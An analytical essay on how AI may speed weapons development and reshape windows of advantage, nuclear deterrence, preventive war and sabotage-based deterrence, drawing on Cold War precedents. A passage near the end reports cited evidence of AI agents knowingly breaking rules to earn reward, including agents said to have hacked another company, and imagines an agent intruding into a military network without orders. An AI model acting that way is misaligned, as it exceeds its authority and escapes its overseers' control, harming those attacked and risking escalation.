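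Some production problems look more suitable for AI. In the Army's hypersonic missile programme, inspectors found that instructions for building the missile were missing, inconsistent or unclear, and the resulting bottleneck delayed the second set of launchers and missiles by at least six months. Software that compares documents could plausibly find such flaws sooner. A Navy programme that uses the same production line also had quality problems there, which better instructions alone might not have prevented.

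A weapon normally reaches initial operational capability only when some units have received it and can operate and maintain it, which requires trained crews, spare parts and often other equipment. A new navigation satellite, for example, is little use until people on the ground have the software to control it. AI tutors and simulators may shorten parts of the training, but crews still need practice with the real equipment, and commanders have to decide how to use it. The US Air Force's slow adoption of laser-guided bombs after 1972 shows how long that decision can take.

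Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy whom Laird quotes, thinks the military impact of AI depends mainly "on the assimilation process". He compares an armed force that cannot absorb new technology to a person sitting at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Staffing problems at the Pentagon make it harder to absorb new technology. Forty of the 48 programmes told GAO they were short of staff or had trouble hiring or keeping them. One lost 38 per cent of its core staff in a year and replaced only a third of those who left. AI could take over some of the programmes' paperwork, but somebody must still be responsible for accepting a weapon as safe and ready.

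### Why software is different

Software needs no factory, because copying a finished program costs almost nothing. Programmers can run many tests at once on ordinary computers and send the program to equipment that is already in service. AI can help with most of this work, so f may be close to 1. With the figures in the second table, a tenfold speed-up of nine-tenths of the work would cut a 12-year programme to about 2.3 years and a six-month programme to about five weeks.

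In the war in Ukraine, when jamming stops a drone from working, its makers can often change the software or radio settings within weeks and keep the same airframe. They also learn quickly whether the change has worked, since crews use the drones every day. Developers of missile submarines and nuclear warheads get no comparable feedback. Even drone makers lose the speed of a software change when countering jamming requires a new part, such as a different radio or a reel of optical fibre, because a factory has to supply it.

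Attackers can develop a cyberattack almost entirely on computers. With a copy of the target's software, they can look for a weakness, then write and test a program to exploit it. GAO warns that any weapon that depends on software can be a target. Attackers still need access to the real system and accurate knowledge of how its owner has set it up, which may take months of spying to obtain. The owner can also remove the weakness, perhaps with the help of AI, before it is exploited, so developing an attack quickly does not guarantee a long advantage.

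Military institutions can slow down even software development. The US Air Force spent more than 13 years and over $7 billion on OCX, a mostly software system for controlling navigation satellites, before its head of acquisition recommended in late 2025 that the Pentagon cancel it. GAO had found in 2019 that the developers were not taking account of future users' comments and that unresolved problems were piling up. AI could have written code faster without getting the developers to act on those comments.

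Changing software that many organisations share is slower still. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method by which a quantum computer could break widely used forms of encryption. According to Laird, the US standards agency began developing replacements only about 20 years later. Part of that delay was reasonable, since nobody had a quantum computer powerful enough to use the method. But even once trusted replacements were available, governments and companies needed years to install them, because they first had to find everywhere they used the old encryption.

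## What the episodes predict for faster development

Faster weapons development can make advantages longer or shorter. The window of advantage is the rival's detection time (D) plus its response time (R), minus the innovator's development time (T). In the earlier example, with T at 8 years, D at 4 and R at 6, the window was two years. AI could shorten each of these three times by a different amount.

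| What becomes twice as fast | T | D | R | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 years |
| Development, detection and response | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 year |
| Development and response | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 years |
| Development only | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 years |
| Response only | 8 | 4 | 3 | None |

If everything speeds up equally, advantages don't last as long. They last longer if only the innovator speeds up, or if the rival can respond faster but does not learn any sooner that it needs to.

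### Uneven acceleration

When T and D are both four years, the rival notices the weapon only as it enters service. This is plausible for software, which satellites cannot photograph. A rival would probably notice a faster hardware project sooner. If development and detection both became twice as fast but the response did not, the window would be four years.

AI speeds up design and programming much more than production, so advantages should last longest when one side can attack with software and the other has to respond with hardware. Suppose a navy writes a program in one year that finds submarines with the sonar it already has, and its rival notices as soon as the program is in use. The advantage lasts six months if the rival can change its submarines' tactics in that time, but ten years if it needs a new class of submarine that takes that long to build.

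Uniform acceleration also has a drawback, because windows become more frequent as they become shorter. If each project starts when the last weapon enters service, the original figures give three two-year windows in 24 years. Doubling the speed gives six one-year windows. The total is six years either way, but leaders have to decide twice as often whether to use their own advantage or fear a rival's. They may also have to decide before anyone has corrected a mistaken estimate. The United States took almost four years to correct its highest estimate of Soviet missiles, so a false alarm of that kind could outlast several real windows.

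For nuclear deterrence, the formula tends to overstate how long a dangerous window lasts, because it leaves out a rival's partial answers. A rival can move some of its missiles or bombers long before it can protect them all. In conventional war a partial answer may not be enough, but a nuclear power that protects a tenth of its force may already have restored its ability to retaliate.

### Would a lead in AI compound?

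The formula also treats each weapon as a separate project, but better AI can help its owner develop the next AI system as well as the next weapon. Suppose that AI capability, on some scale, doubles every year. A country one year ahead has systems twice as capable as its rival's. If research speeds up until capability doubles every three months, a one-year lead makes them 16 times as capable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) warns that such growth could make it practically impossible for other states to catch up while the growth lasted. T would keep falling for the leader while R stayed the same for its rivals.

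The most ambitious version of this argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Supporters of a race to build AGI expect the winner to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept much of this view for the sake of argument but doubt that a small lead would be enough. A very advanced system might overwhelm today's AI but not a system only slightly behind it, so the leader would have to get far ahead and stay there.

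Rivals can stop that by training their own models on the leader's outputs, a method called distillation, or by stealing the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which only the top level can withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state, and most observers put AI companies at level two or three. The nuclear record also suggests that secrets leak. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord examined Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and concluded that even with the project's level of security, rival AI teams would remain close behind.

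In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, reports Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, much less than the four years for which the United States alone had MIRVs. But a rival that copies a model still needs chips to run it. Anthropic also estimated that, if Washington tightened its export restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The company competes with Chinese developers and supports those restrictions, so it is not a neutral source. If its estimate of computing power is roughly right, a country that stole the best American model could run far fewer copies of it than the United States could,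 and its research would go more slowly.

### Alarm and estimates

Sputnik suggests that an AI demonstration will cause the most alarm when people can see it for themselves and the government cannot show them evidence that it is less threatening than it looks. DeepSeek's release in 2025 met the first of these conditions. Public demonstrations may become more common because companies need to impress customers and investors, while governments often prefer to keep weapons secret.

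War also provides demonstrations. During its war with Iran in 2026, the United States said it had struck more than 2,000 targets in four days, and newspapers credited AI with much of the speed. Ferguson thinks it almost certain that these reports both exaggerated AI's role and frightened America's adversaries, but he gives no direct evidence of how the adversaries reacted. Experience may also calm such fears, as Tracy found with the Russian weapons that commentators came to treat as normal.

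The prediction would be wrong if rivals' most striking public demonstrations repeatedly left budgets and policies unchanged. China's 2021 hypersonic test does not count against the prediction, because the public could not observe it.

Judging by the missile gap, estimates of a rival's AI will contain large errors and improve slowly. In 1949 American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters. According to an article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, there will probably be no equivalent way to detect superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. Governments may recognise it only gradually. Even the radioactive dust did not immediately convince some senior American officials that their nuclear monopoly was over.

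Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI, unlike planes and missiles, "escapes easy counting". Analysts can count some of its inputs, such as data centres and chips. Suppose they know a rival's computing power to within 20 per cent, but its algorithms could be anywhere from a third to three times as efficient as their own. The rival's effective computing power could then be anywhere from 0.27 to 3.6 times their central estimate, a more than 13-fold range. The main American estimate of Soviet missiles in February 1960 gave a far narrower range and was badly wrong, so analysts might at least be more honest if they gave a wide one.

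American analysts overestimated Soviet ICBMs around 1960 and underestimated them for most of the following decade, so nuclear history does not show whether future estimates will be too high or too low. The prediction also depends on algorithms mattering about as much as chips, and it would fail if chip counts turned out to be a good guide to what a rival's systems could do. Hatz describes an argument by Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear inspections, that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on hardware. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it.

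### The dispute over nuclear retaliation

MIRVs rewarded a first strike by letting one missile destroy several. AI could do the same if it let an attacker find and destroy nuclear forces that now depend on hiding. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three ways in which it could undermine deterrence:

- Large numbers of fast autonomous weapons could attack nuclear forces and command posts, perhaps without clearly crossing the line into nuclear war.
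- AI could combine intelligence from many sources to locate submarines and mobile missiles.
- Commanders who relied on AI for advice would have less time to think and might be misled by an adversary that had tampered with the system.

Even a state that only suspected its rival could find its forces might keep them ready to fire at short notice and react to ambiguous warnings.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes how drones could follow missile launchers on land and sensors could detect submarines passing through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Algorithms would combine the data almost as it arrived.

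He then gives reasons to doubt that this would disarm anyone. An attacker would have to track all the launchers at once and hit them before they moved, while the defender tried to hide them. Underwater drones have little space or power and cannot communicate easily through water. Watching enough of the ocean would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

Having many launchers also helps the defender. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, one launcher survives on average, and the attacker has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9 per cent per launcher, there would be a one-in-ten chance that at least one survived, and few leaders would accept that risk when a surviving launcher could destroy several cities.

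But the chances may not be independent. All 100 launchers may depend on the same few command links, so a successful cyberattack on those links could stop every crew from receiving an order to fire. This is a more serious danger than tracking individual launchers, because the attacker would not have to succeed 100 times. Mythos makes such an attack easier to imagine. An attacker needs only one useful flaw that the defender has not repaired. The next software update could remove that flaw, which might tempt the attacker to use it early.

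AI can also help the defender. According to a Modern War Institute article, it could insert false images into an enemy's satellite data or direct underwater drones that imitate missile submarines. If ten submarines each had nine convincing decoys, the attacker would have to follow 100 objects instead of ten. Leads in this contest are likely to be brief and hard to judge at the time, according to the article. Governments that are unsure of the balance may build more weapons, but they may also be less willing to risk a first strike.

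The strongest pessimistic argument is that nobody can know what a superintelligence would invent. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon, whose model of preventive war also applies here, thinks countermeasures could defeat such threats and would be hard even for a superintelligence to overcome. They object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. This is a fair warning against complacency, but it gives a planner no reason to expect one breakthrough rather than another, or more benefit to the attacker than to the defender. For large arsenals, the case for continued deterrence is stronger for now, because it relies on known physical limits and on how few weapons need to survive.

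The MIRV episode therefore predicts that AI should make a first strike more attractive where a small attack could disable many weapons, not that it will raise the danger of war in general. Such an attack is most likely to be possible if the weapons are few, fixed or dependent on the same command system. We should also expect a state that begins to doubt its forces would survive to disperse them or prepare to fire them sooner. If such states did neither, the prediction would be wrong.

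### The temptation to automate

Russia could not match precision-guided munitions at first, so it relied more on nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, a state that fears an AI-assisted conventional attack on its nuclear forces may threaten to use those forces early or automate part of its response. Horowitz thinks automation may tempt vulnerable countries, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, more than countries with secure forces.

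Declared policies partly fit this expectation. North Korea announced in 2022 that a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangered its command system. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Russia fits less well. It reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass on authority to launch if an attack killed the leadership, though its nuclear force is large and much of it would probably survive an attack. Horowitz suggests Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because it considers its conventional forces weaker than America's.

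These statements are weak evidence of what the systems do. North Korea has a reason to exaggerate, because the threat of an automatic response would discourage an attack on its leaders. The prediction would be weakened if countries with secure forces automated first, or if vulnerable ones kept people in charge as conventional threats grew. South Korea could provide a test, because it already plans for conventional attacks on North Korean missiles and AI may help it find the missiles.

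Timing may matter as much as vulnerability. Horowitz argues that people tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and judge it accurately only with experience. He considers the first stage the most dangerous. An AI system for detecting missile launches would have to learn largely from simulated attacks because there are hardly any real ones, and officers who trusted it too much might not question a false alarm. A reliable system could instead reduce the danger by detecting launches sooner and giving leaders more time to think.

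### Reacting to announcements

The Soviet Union began responding to SDI before the United States had built a working defence, partly because new missiles took so long to develop. AI could weaken or strengthen this incentive to respond early. If AI shortens the time needed to develop a response, a rival can more safely wait to see whether an announced system works, but waiting becomes riskier if a lead in AI compounds.

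American officials have publicly stated AI ambitions that rivals could react to. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced an "AI acceleration strategy" for the armed forces, and in March the White House called "global AI dominance" a national strategy. Ferguson cites an article in which Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, called for more research into the risks of frontier technologies and special protection for strategic assets. Ferguson considers the fear behind this call rational. But Chen's proposals are defensive and fairly general, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

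So far, China has not clearly repeated the Soviet response to SDI. A large Chinese programme started in response to American announcements, before the United States had a working weapon, would support the prediction. If China instead kept to its existing plans until it saw what American AI could do, that would count against it.

SDI also suggests that the rival will look for a response that is cheaper than copying the technology. Stealing a model costs much less than developing one, and a decoy costs less than the search system that has to recognise it. Supporters of expensive projects may still persuade their own government, as the Soviet defence industry did in 1985.

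### Preventive attack over AI

A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI has a motive to attack before that happens. The rival could promise not to abuse its power, but, as in Fearon's model, nothing would hold it to the promise later. For this reason, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the main dangers of a race to AGI.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a country would attack a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the programme, and bombing the rival's data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power, since the two leading countries are the United States and China. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless, citing a RAND paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. But they note that the United States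 was prepared to risk nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be more likely if one side could see that the other's AI had begun to improve itself very rapidly.

In 1963 and 1964, American officials debating whether to attack China's nuclear programme feared that a strike would miss some sites and only delay the bomb. An attack on China's AI data centres could have a similar result. Large data centres are easier to find than secret nuclear plants, but copies of a model can be kept elsewhere, so destroying the computers would not destroy what the researchers had learned. China also had no nuclear weapons at that time, and it has hundreds now. An open attack is therefore less attractive than it was in 1964.

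A cyberattack can be carried out secretly, which brings it closer to Kennedy's "anonymous airplane" than anything he had. The record suggests that a government worried about a rival's AI will try theft and sabotage long before it considers bombing. An open attack by one nuclear power on another's data centres would refute this prediction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As Hatz explains, each power would refrain from trying to dominate the others through superintelligence because its rivals could attack the infrastructure it needed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that nobody can currently protect a data centre against a well-resourced state, which strengthens the case for this approach. A threat to disable computers is also easier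 to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war.

Deterrence by sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A country with missile submarines can wait until after an attack to retaliate, but a country that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, because afterwards it may be too late. It therefore needs an accurate estimate of the rival's progress just when estimates are likely to be poor. If it waits for proof, it may miss its chance, and if it acts on suspicion, it may attack a programme that was far from superintelligence.

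War could also start over Taiwan, because it makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Ferguson compares the present American lead with the atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and suggests that China may be considering a move against Taiwan before the lead grows. China might not need to invade. Ferguson cites Eyck Freymann, another Hoover Institution scholar, who suggests that Beijing could begin by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenging the United States to resist.

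This scenario is plausible, but Ferguson offers no direct evidence that Chinese leaders think this way. He doubts that the United States and Taiwan would destroy the chip plants, because American AI depends on them. That dependence gives Washington a good reason to protect the plants, but much less reason to spare them once China controls them. China also claimed Taiwan long before anyone needed its chips for AI, so a crisis there would be weak evidence that China was acting out of fear of American AI.

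Governments could try to remove the motive for attack by giving each other guarantees. Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds. In the first, states would preserve the existing balance of power by limiting AI development or sharing its results. In the second, the leading state could keep developing AI but would promise not to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. The leader would prefer this second kind. Its rivals would prefer the first, because a promise that protected only their deterrents might leave them far behind in everything else.

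The second promise would also be very hard to check. A treaty can ban a known technology, as the ABM Treaty largely did with missile defence. To make sure nobody was developing an unknown one, inspectors would eventually have to monitor a country's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie propose chips that could report or restrict their own use, which might bring such monitoring closer to feasible if AI did most of the research. They acknowledge that the idea is speculative and the inspections would still be intrusive.

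### The limits of the nuclear analogy

Most of the writers Hatz reviewed see some similarity between AI and nuclear technology, since both have civilian and military uses and could do harm on a very large scale. They also tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has many uses outside weapons. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence and stability and shows which policies are unlikely to work. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. One study in the review concludes that Moscow rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead, and a similar AI agreement might fail for the same reason.

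The comparison with AI is weakest on who controls the technology. In all five episodes a government owned the new weapon, or claimed to, and largely decided what to reveal. Private companies now build the most advanced AI. Anthropic decided which organisations could use Mythos first and gave access to more than 50. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful new models for a voluntary government review 30 days before release. A government may therefore learn of an important advance by its own country's companies only shortly before its rivals do. If a company publishes a model for anyone to download, rivals get it immediately, and the government may have no head start.

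Unlike nuclear weapons, AI systems may also have goals of their own. Rendall and colleagues argue that countries racing to build superintelligence could neglect safety and lose control of it, which would harm the winner as well as the loser. They cite evidence that current systems sometimes knowingly break their rules to earn a reward, including an investigation of OpenAI agents that had hacked another company, Hugging Face. Such behavior could affect deterrence well before superintelligence exists. If an AI agent broke into another country's military network without orders, that country might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack.

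History is a limited guide. Hatz repeats a warning made in several of the reviewed works that the nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can know how it would have gone under other conditions.

The older cases remain most useful for predicting the slow, physical parts of military power. The Modern War Institute article cites research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, can take decades to spread through an economy. A country whose AI designed a better missile would still have to prepare launch sites for it, and satellites could photograph them, as they photographed launch sites in 1961.
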